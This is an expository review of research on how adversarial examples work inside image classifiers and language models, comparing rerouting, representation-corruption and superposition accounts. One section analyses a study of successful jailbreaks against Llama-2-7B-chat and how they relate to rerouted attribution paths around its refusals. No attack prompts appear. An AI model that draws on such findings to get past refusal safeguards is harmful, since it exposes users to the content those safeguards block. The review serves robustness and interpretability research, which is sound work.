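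They then compared the gates of attacked and ordinary images layer by layer. When an attack turned a tabby cat into a "car wheel", the gates matched those of the original photograph in the early layers, diverged with depth, and resembled those of real car wheels in the high layers. A classifier given only the gates could detect attacked images with an AUC between 0.879 and 0.919. The AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. But when the target was "tiger cat", the path barely diverged, because the two kinds of cat use many of the same channels. The attack still changed the label, so an attack can succeed without a visible change of path, at least by this measure.

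Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, traced paths without training any gates. They started at the output unit for the predicted class, ranked its inputs by activation × weight, and kept the smallest set that supplied half of the unit's value. They repeated this for each unit they kept until they reached the image. They then merged the paths of all correctly classified training images of a class into a class path. Their similarity score is the share of connections in an image's path that also lie in the class path of its predicted class.

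The score was almost always 1 for ordinary handwritten digits and mostly lower for attacked ones. On AlexNet, attacks lowered the score most in the middle of the network. Qiu and colleagues used these differences to build a detector, which had an AUC of 0.92 to 0.95 on digits. On AlexNet, the AUC was about 0.85 for most attacks that accept any wrong label, but 0.82 for an iterated attack closely related to PGD.

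Qiu and colleagues also traced a path back from the class that the network ranked second. For an attacked photograph of a dog, that class is often "dog". The second-ranked paths of attacked images matched their class paths better than those of ordinary images did. Of the findings on image networks, this one fits the rerouting view best, since some processing typical of dogs seems to continue after the label has changed. However, the comparison was with second-ranked paths on ordinary images, not with the winning "dog" path on the clean photograph, so the result doesn't show how much of that processing survived.

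Other studies suggest that attacked images do not fully adopt the route of their new class. *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling*, a 2019 study of CIFAR-10, found that images of dogs misclassified as trucks after an attack took different paths from both ordinary dogs and ordinary trucks. *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network* (2024) found that the pathways of attacked images were further from those of the target class than were the pathways of ordinary images from other classes. An attacked image could move towards the target's route, as Wang and colleagues observed, and still take an unusual version of it. Both a computational shortcut and a distorted representation would produce an unusual path.

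### Did these studies find a bypass?

Both ways of tracing a path depend on the network's prediction. Wang and colleagues fit their gates to reproduce that prediction, which is "car wheel" for the attacked cat, and Qiu and colleagues start tracing from the unit for the predicted class. A different prediction therefore almost guarantees a different path in the last layers, and that difference is little evidence of whether the attack bypassed the usual processing in earlier layers.

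The gates can also create paths that the original network did not use. In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) point out that removing one unit changes the inputs of later units and can switch on some that were off. They examined the 10% of units that each method ranked highest in VGG-16, over 1,000 images. When the gates started at 1, as in the original method, about 8% of those units had been inactive before the pruning. The figure was 69% for a greedy procedure they designed to expose the problem. A small subnetwork can therefore reproduce a prediction without being the part that produced it, although the 8% figure suggests that most units in the paths found by the original method were at least active.

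Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, tested for a bypass. They optimised masks that hide parts of an image while keeping its original class score as high as possible. For each clean image, they found the channels near the end of the network that supported the prediction by setting channels to zero one at a time until the class probability had halved. They then removed those channels while the network processed the masked images.

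With the optimised masks, 79% of the score remained on VGG-16 and 82% on ResNet-50, compared with only 36% to 46% for masks based on other methods of ranking pixels. Removing the same number of random channels had almost no effect. Optimisation can therefore find inputs that reach a class largely through channels the clean prediction did not depend on.

The masked images are not adversarial examples, since the masks hide large areas and the intended class stays the same. They produced the clearest rerouting in an image network, but they also greatly changed its activations. Near the end of VGG-16, the cosine similarity between clean and masked activations, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, was only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the standard method Grad-CAM++.

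*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a smaller example that involves an actual attack. It compares two circuits for a CIFAR-10 photograph of a bird, one chosen by sampling and one that provably keeps working under small perturbations. The second circuit retains an extra first-layer filter. A component that seems unnecessary for one set of images may therefore matter under attack, but the comparison covers only one image, and the paper does not claim that the filter carries the attack's effect.

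### Measuring paths in a language model

Wagle and colleagues studied Llama-2-7B-chat, a chatbot model with 32 layers. The model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words). Attention layers move information between positions in the text, while other layers, called multi-layer perceptrons or MLPs, process information within each position (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*).

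A single unit in an MLP often responds to many unrelated things, so researchers train a transcoder, a second network that imitates the MLP but uses only a few active features out of a large set. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) showed how to trace influence from one such feature to another. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, uses a related replacement for the MLPs to draw attribution graphs, which map how features influence each other and the output on a particular prompt.

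Wagle and colleagues trained a transcoder with 4,096 features for each layer. Each active feature is a node in their graph, and the weight of the edge from feature i to feature j is

wᵢⱼ = (activation of i) × (gradient of j's input with respect to i's activation)

They kept the 80 strongest edges into each node. The weight A of a path is the product of its edge weights. For each of the 20 strongest paths on the clean prompt, they calculated

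rerouting = | A(attacked) − A(clean) | ÷ A(clean)

and averaged the results. A score of 0.5 means that the weights changed by half on average.

Wagle and colleagues' main dataset has 30 pairs of prompts, each with a harmless request and a jailbreak. The model refused 26 of the jailbreaks, and four succeeded. They tested whether success correlated with rerouting or with any of three simpler measures.

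| Measure | Correlation with success | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of nodes without a match in the other graph | 0.210 | +0.010 to +0.483 | 0.264 |
| Number of features that the jailbreak weakens | −0.127 | −0.227 to −0.003 | 0.503 |
| Number of new features | 0.163 | −0.070 to +0.605 | 0.389 |
| Rerouting | 0.461 | +0.189 to +0.722 | 0.010 |

They conclude that successful jailbreaks redirect the computation and that counting active features does not detect this. The result looks stronger among the 11 prompts that lead from a harmless subject to a harmful request. The four successes scored from 0.88 to 1.49, and the seven refused prompts from 0.12 to 0.67. If the scores were unrelated to success, the four successes would have the four highest scores only once in 330 times.

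### How much four successes can show

The correlation depends heavily on individual prompts. If the model had refused the highest-scoring of the four prompts, the correlation would be about 0.32 and the p-value about 0.09, based on the published figures. Correcting for testing four measures raises the original p-value from 0.01 to 0.04, just below the usual 0.05 threshold.

Wagle and colleagues write that only the interval for rerouting excludes zero, but in their table the intervals for unmatched nodes and weakened features exclude zero too, although neither measure has a p-value near 0.05. They obtained the intervals by repeatedly redrawing the 30 pairs at random. Because there are so few successes, a redraw may contain only one or none. The intervals therefore don't reliably show which measure works.

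The clean separation among the 11 prompts also calls for some caution, because the threshold came from the same 11 results and one of the successes joined the group only after an automatic classification had put it elsewhere. The separation does not hold for the full dataset. The published averages imply that the other 19 refused prompts had a mean score of about 0.63, well above the 0.37 for the seven refused prompts in the group. The spread of the scores implies that at least one of the 19 exceeded 0.9, which is higher than the lowest-scoring success, so a refusal can come with as much rerouting as a successful jailbreak.

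The outcomes are also somewhat uncertain, because the experiment generated only ten tokens per reply and two of the four successes begin with words that could introduce a refusal. Wagle and colleagues report that both of these replies go on to give technical content.

### Different subjects in each pair

Unlike the two versions of the dog photograph, the paired prompts differ in wording, length and subject. A high rerouting score may therefore mean only that the model is processing a different text, and successful jailbreaks may be the ones whose wording strays further from the original subject. Wagle and colleagues reply that two of their prompts sought the same kind of harmful information, but the refused one scored 0.63 and the successful one 1.49. This evidence is useful, but it compares only two prompts, each paired with a different clean prompt.

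The harmless prompts are also a poor baseline for a claim about safety mechanisms, because they give the model nothing to refuse, so the features that produce refusals may not be active. Wagle and colleagues count any feature that loses more than half of its activation as "safety suppression", whatever the feature does. They did not identify the features that detect a harmful request or cause a refusal, so they could not test whether those features stayed active during a successful jailbreak. A better test would have compared a jailbreak with a plainly worded request that the model refuses, with both seeking the same information.

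Wagle and colleagues ran the analysis again on 500 new pairs whose prompts had unrelated subjects. The model complied with 42 of the jailbreaks, but the rerouting score was 0.000 for all 500 pairs. They explain that their program compares only paths that occur in both graphs, and these pairs had none, so the score was undefined and the program returned zero. They reasonably treat this as a limit on where the method applies, but the zeros also conflict with the formula, under which a path that disappears completely should score 1. Because the program returns zero when every path has disappeared, the most complete rerouting possible would look like no rerouting. The 500 pairs therefore neither confirm nor contradict the original correlation.

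### What the graphs leave out

The main graphs cover only the first six of the model's 32 layers, so they can't show which connections ultimately determine whether the model refuses or complies. Their edges also connect features only at the same position in the text. The graphs therefore omit any influence that attention carries from one word to another, even though attention is an obvious place to look for rerouting.

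When Wagle and colleagues extended the analysis of the 30 pairs to the first 16 layers, the correlation between rerouting and success fell to 0.213 (p = 0.258). The scores from the two analyses were almost unrelated (correlation −0.059). Wagle and colleagues blame transcoders that imitate the model badly in layer 3 and in layers 5 to 10, counting from 0. But the original analysis also used layers 3 and 5, where the transcoders accounted for only 21% and 44% of the variance, and layer 3 had the worst fit of all 32. If poor transcoders make the longer paths unreliable, they may make the shorter ones unreliable too.

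The graphs reproduce the model's output well only with correction terms that add back what the transcoders miss. In a test on ten samples, removing these terms raised the divergence between the graph's predictions and the model's from 0.0014 to about 47. Much of the computation may therefore run through the corrections, which nobody can interpret as features.

### Removing the new features

Wagle and colleagues also tried to reverse the four successful jailbreaks. In each case they set the three new features with the largest activations to zero, but the model still did not refuse. They infer that the jailbreak spreads its effect over many features, and note that the top three accounted for only about 15% of the total activation of new features.

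A distributed cause would explain the failures, but it fits one of the four cases less well. The graph for that case contained only three new features, so the intervention should have removed all of them, yet the model still complied. The cause may have been in later layers, in the correction terms or in features that had only become weaker. The new features may also have been a side effect of the change of subject. In any case, the experiment removed features but did not test the paths, so its failure does not support the rerouting explanation over any other that involves many components.

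### Separating routes from activations

A more basic problem would remain even with a thousand successful jailbreaks and perfect transcoders. Each edge weight depends partly on the activation of the feature at its start, so a path's weight can change either because the route changed or because the features along it activated differently.

Dunefsky and colleagues give a formula that makes this explicit. For two transcoder features at the same position in the text,

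contribution = (activation of the earlier feature) × (decoder vector · encoder vector)

The decoder vector describes what the earlier feature adds to the information that later layers share, and the encoder vector describes what the later feature responds to. Their dot product, which is the strength of the connection, is fixed once training ends, so only the earlier feature's activation can differ between two prompts. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) derives the same formula for image models, provided the later feature remains among those the transcoder selects. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) calculates the edges of an attribution graph in a similar way, multiplying the source feature's activation by its decoder vector and a gradient.

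The edges in Wagle and colleagues' study also stay at one position. If their gradients run directly between transcoder features, then nearly all of what they call rerouting must come from changed activations. If the gradients instead pass through the model's original MLPs, the gradients can also vary with the prompt. They do not report the contributions of activations and gradients separately, so it is unclear from their scores how much each contributed.

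For example, suppose the dog-head unit adds twice its activation to the dog score. The path from the ear detector to the score then has weight (ear × 0.5) × (dog head × 2). One attack might weaken the ear detector, and another might leave it alone but raise s until the dog-head unit shuts off.

| | Clean | Weaker ear | Dog-head unit off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear detector | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Evidence against a dog, s | 0 | 0 | 2 |
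| Dog-head unit | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Path weight | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Rerouting score | – | 0.67 | 1 |

Weakening the ear detector gives a rerouting score of 0.67, although the signal takes the same route and every connection works as before. The other attack is much closer to real rerouting, because the ear detector stays at 2 but loses its influence. However, the dog-head unit drops from 1.5 to 0, so someone who examined only that unit's layer would say that the attack had corrupted the representation. In a network like this, rerouting at one layer changes activations at the next, so anyone who claims that the features stayed intact has to specify which features and at which layer.

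For a single edge, it is easy to separate the two factors. If a is the activation and g the gradient, and a′ and g′ are their values under attack, the change in the edge weight is

a′g′ − ag = g(a′ − a) + a(g′ − g) + (a′ − a)(g′ − g)

The first term comes from the changed feature, the second from its changed influence, and the third from both together. A large second term in layers where the relevant features barely changed would be good evidence for rerouting. In the example, weakening the ear detector makes the second and third terms zero for both edges.

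Attention offers a better chance of finding such a case. Dunefsky and colleagues express the contribution of one position to another as an attention score multiplied by a fixed function of the activations at the source. The score can fall while the source activations stay the same, so that the information is still present at the source but no longer reaches its destination. Kamath and colleagues have added explanations of attention patterns to attribution graphs, so researchers could look for this directly. But the score depends on activations at both positions, so if the source activations did not change, something at the destination must have.

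After finding a changed route, researchers would still have to show that it caused the wrong answer. They would need to restore the clean attention scores during the attacked run, recompute the activations that depend on them, and check whether the model refuses again. They can also test a proposed circuit as *ASGuard* (2025) does, by disabling every edge outside it and checking that the behaviour remains. Wagle and colleagues define interventions on edges and paths in their method, but they only removed individual features in their experiments.

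## The view that attacks distort representations layer by layer

The corruption view focuses on the changed activations that rerouting also depends on. On this view, a change to the dog photograph that is too small to see grows from layer to layer, until the late layers' activations resemble those for a cat. The final step then works normally, but on activations that are already wrong.

### How a small change can grow

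What matters is the size of the perturbation relative to the signal, meaning the activations for the clean photograph. A layer that multiplies everything by 1.5 enlarges both equally and does no harm. But suppose each layer can stretch the perturbation 1.5 times relative to the signal. Over ten layers, the perturbation can grow by a factor of

1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58

If an attack changes every pixel by 8/255 and a typical pixel value is 0.5, the perturbation starts at about 6% of the signal. If it then grows by a factor of about 1.5 relative to the signal at each layer, it is as large as the signal after seven layers and more than three times as large after ten.

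The factor of 58 is an upper bound. A layer stretches a perturbation by the full amount only in certain directions, and the next layer may stretch different ones. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two activations by 1.5 and the second by 0.5, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer can stretch a perturbation by a factor of 1.5, so the bound for the pair is 2.25. But together they multiply both activations by 0.75, so every perturbation shrinks. Random noise spreads over all directions, so little of it lies in those along which perturbations keep growing from layer to layer. An attacker can look for those directions with the gradient, which takes all the layers into account at once.

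The bounds can be very large for real networks. Szegedy and colleagues calculated how far each of the eight weight layers in AlexNet could stretch a perturbation, this time in absolute size, and got values from 2.75 to 11. The product of these values is about 790,000. They point out that large bounds don't prove that adversarial examples exist, although small enough bounds would rule them out.

Limits on the weights alone can also make a network look more stable than it is. In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) studied batch normalization, which rescales each activation according to its size across a batch of images. They proved that the largest possible stretch can grow exponentially with depth even if every weight matrix only rotates or reflects its input. In their construction, one of two almost identical inputs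 contains a trace of a direction that the other lacks. Repeated normalization enlarges this trace while the total size of the activations stays fixed, so the trace becomes a larger share of the signal.

They chose the weights to make this happen, and their theorem assumes that the network recomputes the scale for each batch, whereas classifiers usually fix it after training. Their experiments on small images are closer to practice. In these, random noise that introduced new directions lowered accuracy much more than the same level of noise within the image's existing directions.

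There is also some evidence of compounding in a trained transformer. *Later Is Better* (2026) reports how much a disturbance could be amplified from each of the 12 layers of DeiT-S, an image classifier. Amplification was highest from the earliest layers and fell almost steadily with depth (rank correlation of −0.92 or stronger), as expected if a disturbance that enters earlier passes through more layers that can enlarge it. However, the inputs were clean photographs and photographs with heavy everyday corruptions, not attacked ones.

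### Error amplification

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) found this growth while building a defence, described in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*. They put a denoising network in front of Inception v3, an image classifier, and trained it to make attacked photographs match the clean ones pixel by pixel. The better of two designs removed more than 60% of the pixel error from attacks with a budget of 16/255, but the classifier did no better than without it.

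| Input to the classifier | Pixel error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked photographs | 0.0437 | 14.4% |
| After a simple denoiser trained on pixels | 0.0360 | 36.7% |
| After a better denoiser trained on pixels | 0.0164 | 13.8% |
| After the better design trained on the classifier's scores | higher than without denoising | 69.2% |

To find out why, they measured the perturbation at each layer l relative to the signal:

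E_l = ‖ f_l(perturbed) − f_l(clean) ‖ ÷ ‖ f_l(clean) ‖

Here f_l is the activations of layer l, and the bars denote the sum of absolute values. Liao and colleagues averaged the results over 30 images. The small perturbation that remained after pixel denoising grew through the layers, and at the top it was close to the level for the original attack and far above that for random noise. They called this growth the error amplification effect.

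They then trained the denoiser to reproduce the classifier's final scores for the clean photograph, instead of its pixels. This is the last row of the table. The perturbation at the top layer fell almost to the level for random noise, although the images were now further from the clean photographs, pixel for pixel, than the attacked ones had been. (The attacks took no account of the denoisers, so the accuracies say little about protection against an attacker who knows the defence.)

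The comparison with random noise is good evidence that networks amplify crafted perturbations more than arbitrary ones, but weaker evidence of corruption. Any successful attack changes the final scores, and E_l can't show whether "dog" is still readable in earlier layers because it treats all directions alike. The second denoiser's success also fits the data-shortcut view, since a denoiser could restore the scores by cancelling a brittle pattern.

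### Activity in the wrong places

A feature map records how strongly one pattern detector responds at each position in an image. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) compared feature maps from the middle of a ResNet-50 for clean and attacked photographs. The attack, PGD, could change each pixel value by up to 16 on a scale of 256. In one example, it made the network classify a digital clock as a "space heater". The map for the clean photograph was active mainly on meaningful parts of the picture, while the map for the attacked one was also active across irrelevant regions. Xie and colleagues argue that such false activations can overwhelm the true ones and cause the error.

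These false activations resemble the nonexistent whiskers in the example with h₁ and h₂, and the maps suggest that they arise well before the final scores. But the evidence is pictures of a few channels, with no random-noise images for comparison, and interpreting them this way assumes that a strong activation represents meaningful content. Xie and colleagues acknowledged that the noise is easy to see but hard to measure, partly because changing the architecture or training alters the scale of all the features. They still believed it was real and built networks that filter it out.

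### Giving one photograph the representation of another

The most direct demonstration that representations can go wrong is older than either of these studies. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, ignored the label altogether and attacked a chosen layer. They took a source photograph, say of a car, and an unrelated guide photograph, say of a dog, and looked for an image I that would

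minimise ‖ φ(I) − φ(guide) ‖², with no pixel more than 10/255 from the source

where φ gives the activations of the chosen layer. They worked mainly with Caffenet, a close relative of AlexNet, and a late layer known as FC7, which has 4,096 activations. To a person, the result still looked like the car, with no trace of the dog.

At FC7, the attack reduced the distance to the guide to an average of 12% of its original value. In a test with 100 random pairs, the network gave the attacked image the guide's label in 95 cases and the source's label in none. For 71% of pairs, the attacked image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours in the training set. The attacked activations also looked like those of an ordinary photograph in two further tests. One fitted a probability distribution to the guide's neighbours, and the other compared the directions from one point to another.

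Sabour and colleagues also reconstructed pictures from the activations of different layers. The pictures looked more like the source at lower layers and more like the guide at higher layers, as the corruption view predicts.

The weighted-sum argument of Goodfellow and colleagues doesn't explain this result well. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source photograph, the attack never brought the distance below 80% of the original. Training may not explain the result either, because the average distance at FC7 also fell to 12% in a network with random orthonormal weights. A representation attack therefore doesn't need brittle patterns learned from data. But the random network had no learned content to corrupt, so similar activations alone don't prove that an attack has destroyed the network's information about what is in the picture.

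In the trained network, the experiment proves that a small perturbation can corrupt a late representation so much that the activations are almost those of a different photograph, the guide. An error then follows almost automatically, since the later layers receive nearly the same input as they would for the guide. But an error doesn't require this kind of corruption. Many sets of activations produce the label "dog", and an ordinary attack on the output doesn't favor those that resemble the activations for a real dog photograph. The experiment searched directly for images with similar representations, so its success doesn't show what an attack that only raises the loss will find.

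More recent attacks also aim to distort representations. *VEAttack* (2025) targets only the vision encoder of an image-text model, the part that turns the picture into vectors for the language model. *LAMP* (2026) includes a loss that pushes the activations in every layer of the language model away from their clean values. Because both attacks are designed to corrupt representations, their success would not show that attacks without that goal work the same way.

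### What attacks on the output do to late layers

Sabour and colleagues generated ordinary adversarial examples, which are made only to produce a wrong label, and counted how many active units each attacked image shared with its source. Each figure below is the number of units active in both images divided by the number active in either.

| Layer of Caffenet | Attack on the representation | Attack on the label |
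|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 78% | 94% |
| Third convolutional layer | 60% | 85% |
| Fifth convolutional layer | 33% | 70% |
| FC7 | 12% | 39% |

The overlap falls with depth in both columns, so ordinary label attacks disturb the late layers far more than the early ones. They disturb every layer less than the attack on the representation, but smaller perturbations may explain part of the difference, because label attacks search for the smallest change that works. The activations they produced were also less natural. They weren't close to those of any real photograph, and the probability distribution around their nearest neighbour fitted them poorly.

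It is hard to judge how much damage a 39% overlap represents without knowing the overlap for random noise, or for two photographs of the same kind of dog. A low overlap could also fit either view of what happens inside the network. Sabour and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the attack has closed some activation paths and opened others, which is close to the rerouting view.

*Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) supports the corruption view more directly. It compares distances in the last convolutional layer after attacks towards a chosen class. Many attacked images were further from real images of their original class than those real images typically are from each other, and the great majority had moved closer to the target class. So a late representation can resemble another class even when the attacker didn't choose a photograph to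 imitate.

Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, reached a different conclusion about how much survives. They compared three PGD attacks on the output with their own attack on the activations at every layer. Their attack weakens the activations that are strong on the clean photograph and strengthens the weak ones. Every attack ran for ten steps and could change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. On ResNet-152, the output attacks moved the vector just before the final scores by a cosine distance of 0.37 to 0.60, where 0 means no change of direction and 1 means a right angle. Their attack moved it by 0.81. The gap was much smaller on Inception v3, where the output attacks moved the vector by 0.41 to 0.51 and theirs moved it by 0.55.

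Ganeshan and colleagues then reconstructed pictures from a late layer of Inception v3. After an ordinary PGD attack, the reconstruction closely resembled the one from the clean photograph, but after their own attack the original content had disappeared. They conclude that attacks on the output leave usable information about the clean image in the deep features.

These reconstructions, like those of Sabour and colleagues, need careful interpretation. The attacked photograph would always be a perfect reconstruction, since it produces exactly the right activations, and a person still sees the original object in it. The method therefore can't show that the activations rule out a picture of the object. It shows which picture the search finds most easily, and on that test ordinary attacks do much less damage than attacks designed to cause it. Probes trained on the middle layers are a more standard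 test of what remains readable.

### Gradual growth or a few jumps?

In recent measurements, corruption appears to build up less evenly across layers than in the calculation with 1.5. Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, followed 500 pairs of clean and attacked images through ViT-B, a vision transformer with 12 layers numbered from 0. They tracked the class token, the vector the model uses to predict the label. Its clean and attacked versions stayed very similar in layers 0 to 2, diverged gradually in layers 3 to 8, and separated sharply in layers 9 to 11.

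Islam and colleagues also looked for units that were among the most influential on the attacked image but not on the clean one. These units were rare in the early layers but made up as much as 60% to 70% of the top 2% of units by influence in the later layers, before their share dropped sharply at the very end. However, the study used the kind of attack that Sabour and colleagues introduced, which adjusts an image until its final representation matches that of a target photograph. The sharp change in the last layers is therefore partly a result of the attack's objective.

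For ordinary attacks, the most detailed figures come from convolutional networks. In *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), Yun, Masukawa and colleagues tested two ResNets and two VGG networks on three datasets each. For each step from one stage of a network to the next, they divided the average squared change in activations after the step by the change before it. They set a threshold for each step using harmless alterations such as cropping, flipping and random noise. At least one step exceeded its threshold for 87.5% of attacked images, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones. On average, the largest ratio made up 70% of the sum of all the ratios.

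The 70% figure overstates how concentrated the growth is, because it adds growth factors that actually multiply. If four steps enlarge a perturbation by factors of 8, 2, 2 and 2, the largest makes up 57% of the sum, yet the other three together also enlarge the perturbation eightfold. The ratios also aren't relative to the size of the signal, so any perturbation will seem strongly amplified when it enters a layer with larger activations. The thresholds correct for this because the harmless alterations pass through the same layers, but the 70% figure doesn't.

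The location of the largest step varied with the dataset and the network. On CIFAR-100, and for the ResNets on ImageNet, it was most often the step into the last convolutional stage. For the VGG networks on ImageNet, it was the first stage. In all four CIFAR-10 networks, it was the step from the last representation to the final scores. This result suits the corruption view least, because the representation was already complete before the largest step.

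A jump may not be necessary at all. About 24% of images from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which works on the margin between the correct class and its nearest rival, and 20% from AutoAttack exceeded no threshold at any step. For PGD the figure was under 0.1%. (Some of these images may have failed to fool the network, because the counts include everything the attacks generated.)

### Image-text models

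The evidence on image-text models is patchier. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) includes a supplementary test on the 32-layer Qwen-VL. Attacked pictures changed the attention weights most in layers 20 to 28 and very little in layers 1 to 10. This matches the late divergence in ViT-B, but rerouting could equally explain the change in attention.

*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) compares ordinary and adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in the same space. The robustness of the fine-tuned versions was already largely present in the shallow layers, and the first block had changed so much that it resembled no layer of the ordinary model. The paper's explanation is that the early layers suppress the perturbation before later ones can spread the error. This fits the idea that the error grows with depth, although a comparison between two models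 can't prove it.

Attacked images also appear to sit in regions that are stable against small disturbances but not large ones. In *Beyond False Stability* (2026), weak random noise added to the pixels moved the CLIP representations of attacked images slightly less than those of clean images, while strong noise moved them much more than those of clean images.

Finally, an attack can change the output greatly while moving the representation only slightly. *Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization* (2026) studies perturbed pictures that make image-text models write extremely long replies. The CLIP representations of the clean and attacked pictures had cosine similarities of about 0.96 to 0.99. A long reply is a different failure from a wrong label, and CLIP's final representation may not reflect changes elsewhere in the model. But even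 a similarity of 0.96 allows a decisive change along one direction.

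## The view that attacks exploit features sharing the same dimensions

Xie and colleagues found that attacked photographs activated detectors in places where there was nothing to detect. One possible explanation is that features share dimensions. A layer with 512 activations has only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but a network may need to represent thousands of features. It can do so if their directions overlap, which is known as superposition. Activity in one feature then looks like slight activity in others, and an attacker can add up many of these small false signals until the network's answer changes.

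### Storing more features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions. One of their networks had to represent five features with two activations and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Features that rarely occur together rarely interfere with each other, so the network gained more from storing the extra features than it lost to interference. Large layers can store far more features this way, because the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

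To see the cost, suppose that feature i has an activation aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1. The layer's vector is the sum

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

and the next layer reads feature j by taking the dot product of h with vⱼ. Because vⱼ · vⱼ = 1, this gives

readout of j = aⱼ + (sum over all other features i of aᵢ × (vᵢ · vⱼ))

The first term is the feature's own activation, and the rest is interference. The overlap vᵢ · vⱼ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so perpendicular features don't interfere.

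On ordinary inputs, most of the aᵢ are zero, which keeps interference small, and a network can also learn to ignore signals below some threshold. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point out that neither safeguard is adapted to adversarial attacks, which can slightly activate many features, each in the direction that does the most harm.

Some common networks can't avoid overlap. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ResNet-18, which computes scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 activations. But a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 computes ten scores from 2,048 activations, so it has more than enough dimensions to keep the class directions perpendicular. For such a network, the superposition account has to rely on features in earlier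 layers, or on the network using fewer dimensions than it has.

### Five classes in two dimensions

Suppose each of five inputs measures the evidence for a different class, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. A network stores all five inputs in two activations, along directions 72° apart. Neighbouring directions have an overlap of cos 72°, or about 0.309, and all other pairs have an overlap of cos 144°, or about −0.809.

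With inputs of 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, the score of the first class is

0.6 + 0.309 × (0.5 + 0.3) − 0.809 × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.362

The second class scores 0.293, so the network correctly chooses the first. An attacker then raises the third input by 0.04 and lowers the fifth by 0.04.

| Class | Clean input | Clean score | Attacked input | Attacked score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.362 | 0.60 | 0.317 |
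| 2 | 0.50 | 0.293 | 0.50 | 0.337 |
| 3 | 0.30 | −0.181 | 0.34 | −0.109 |
| 4 | 0.30 | −0.405 | 0.30 | −0.405 |
| 5 | 0.30 | −0.069 | 0.26 | −0.141 |

The network now predicts the second class, although the attacker changed neither of the two leading inputs. Raising the third input adds 0.012 to the second score and subtracts 0.032 from the first, because the third direction is next to the second and far from the first. Lowering the fifth input adds 0.032 to the second score and subtracts 0.012 from the first.

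If each class had its own dimension, the scores would equal the inputs, and changing the third and fifth inputs would not affect the first two scores. Even an attacker who lowered the first input by 0.04 and raised the second by 0.04 would fail, because the first score would still be higher, at 0.56 against 0.54.

This account shares something with both sides of the dispute, because the weakness lies in how the network stores features, while the attack works through how the network reads them. Two activations can't hold five independent numbers. The attacked inputs produce exactly the same two activations as the inputs 0.235, 0.265, 0, 0 and 0, for which the second class is correct. No decoder given only these activations could classify both sets of inputs correctly, so the representation at this layer is corrupted in the strictest sense.

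The network still stores the third and fifth inputs in the usual way. The error arises because the readouts for the first two classes also pick up evidence about those inputs. This resembles a shortcut, since irrelevant evidence affects a decision. It isn't a computational shortcut in the sense of a bypass, because the same weights produce the right answer on the clean inputs. It also need not be a data shortcut, because the attack would still work if the third input were equally common alongside the first and second classes in ordinary data.

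### Controlling superposition in small networks

In a network without superposition, the output for the first feature depends on the inputs with weights (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the weights are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is a small number, and an attacker can use each of the extra weights. Elhage and colleagues tested this with perturbations of up to 10% of the average length of an input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They added that unlimited training data may not help, since superposition can still be the best solution for sparse data. They hesitated to say how much of this applies to real networks, and acknowledged compelling explanations of adversarial examples that don't involve superposition.

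Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment to test cause and effect in both directions. Their networks compress 100 features into 20 activations and then reconstruct them:

reconstruction = max(0, Wᵀ(Wx) + b)

They trained 30 of these networks, varying how often each feature was present from 100% to 10% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition made larger errors under attack. The correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99 with the kind of attack Elhage and colleagues had used. A more conventional gradient attack showed the same trend, except that vulnerability dipped when the features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions.

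Changing how often features occur also changes the test inputs, so the comparison is partly confounded. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should, if anything, make the effect look smaller, because inputs with fewer active features give a gradient attack fewer units to act through. These networks have no classes, so a successful attack worsens the reconstruction rather than producing a wrong label.

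To test the other direction, they trained new networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks trained on equally sparse data. In one pair they examined closely, average interference was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Many robust networks were also less vulnerable than their amount of superposition would predict, which suggests that the arrangement of features matters as well as their number. Elhage and colleagues had also briefly tried adversarial training and found that it removed superposition completely only when the attacks were as large as 80% of the input's length.

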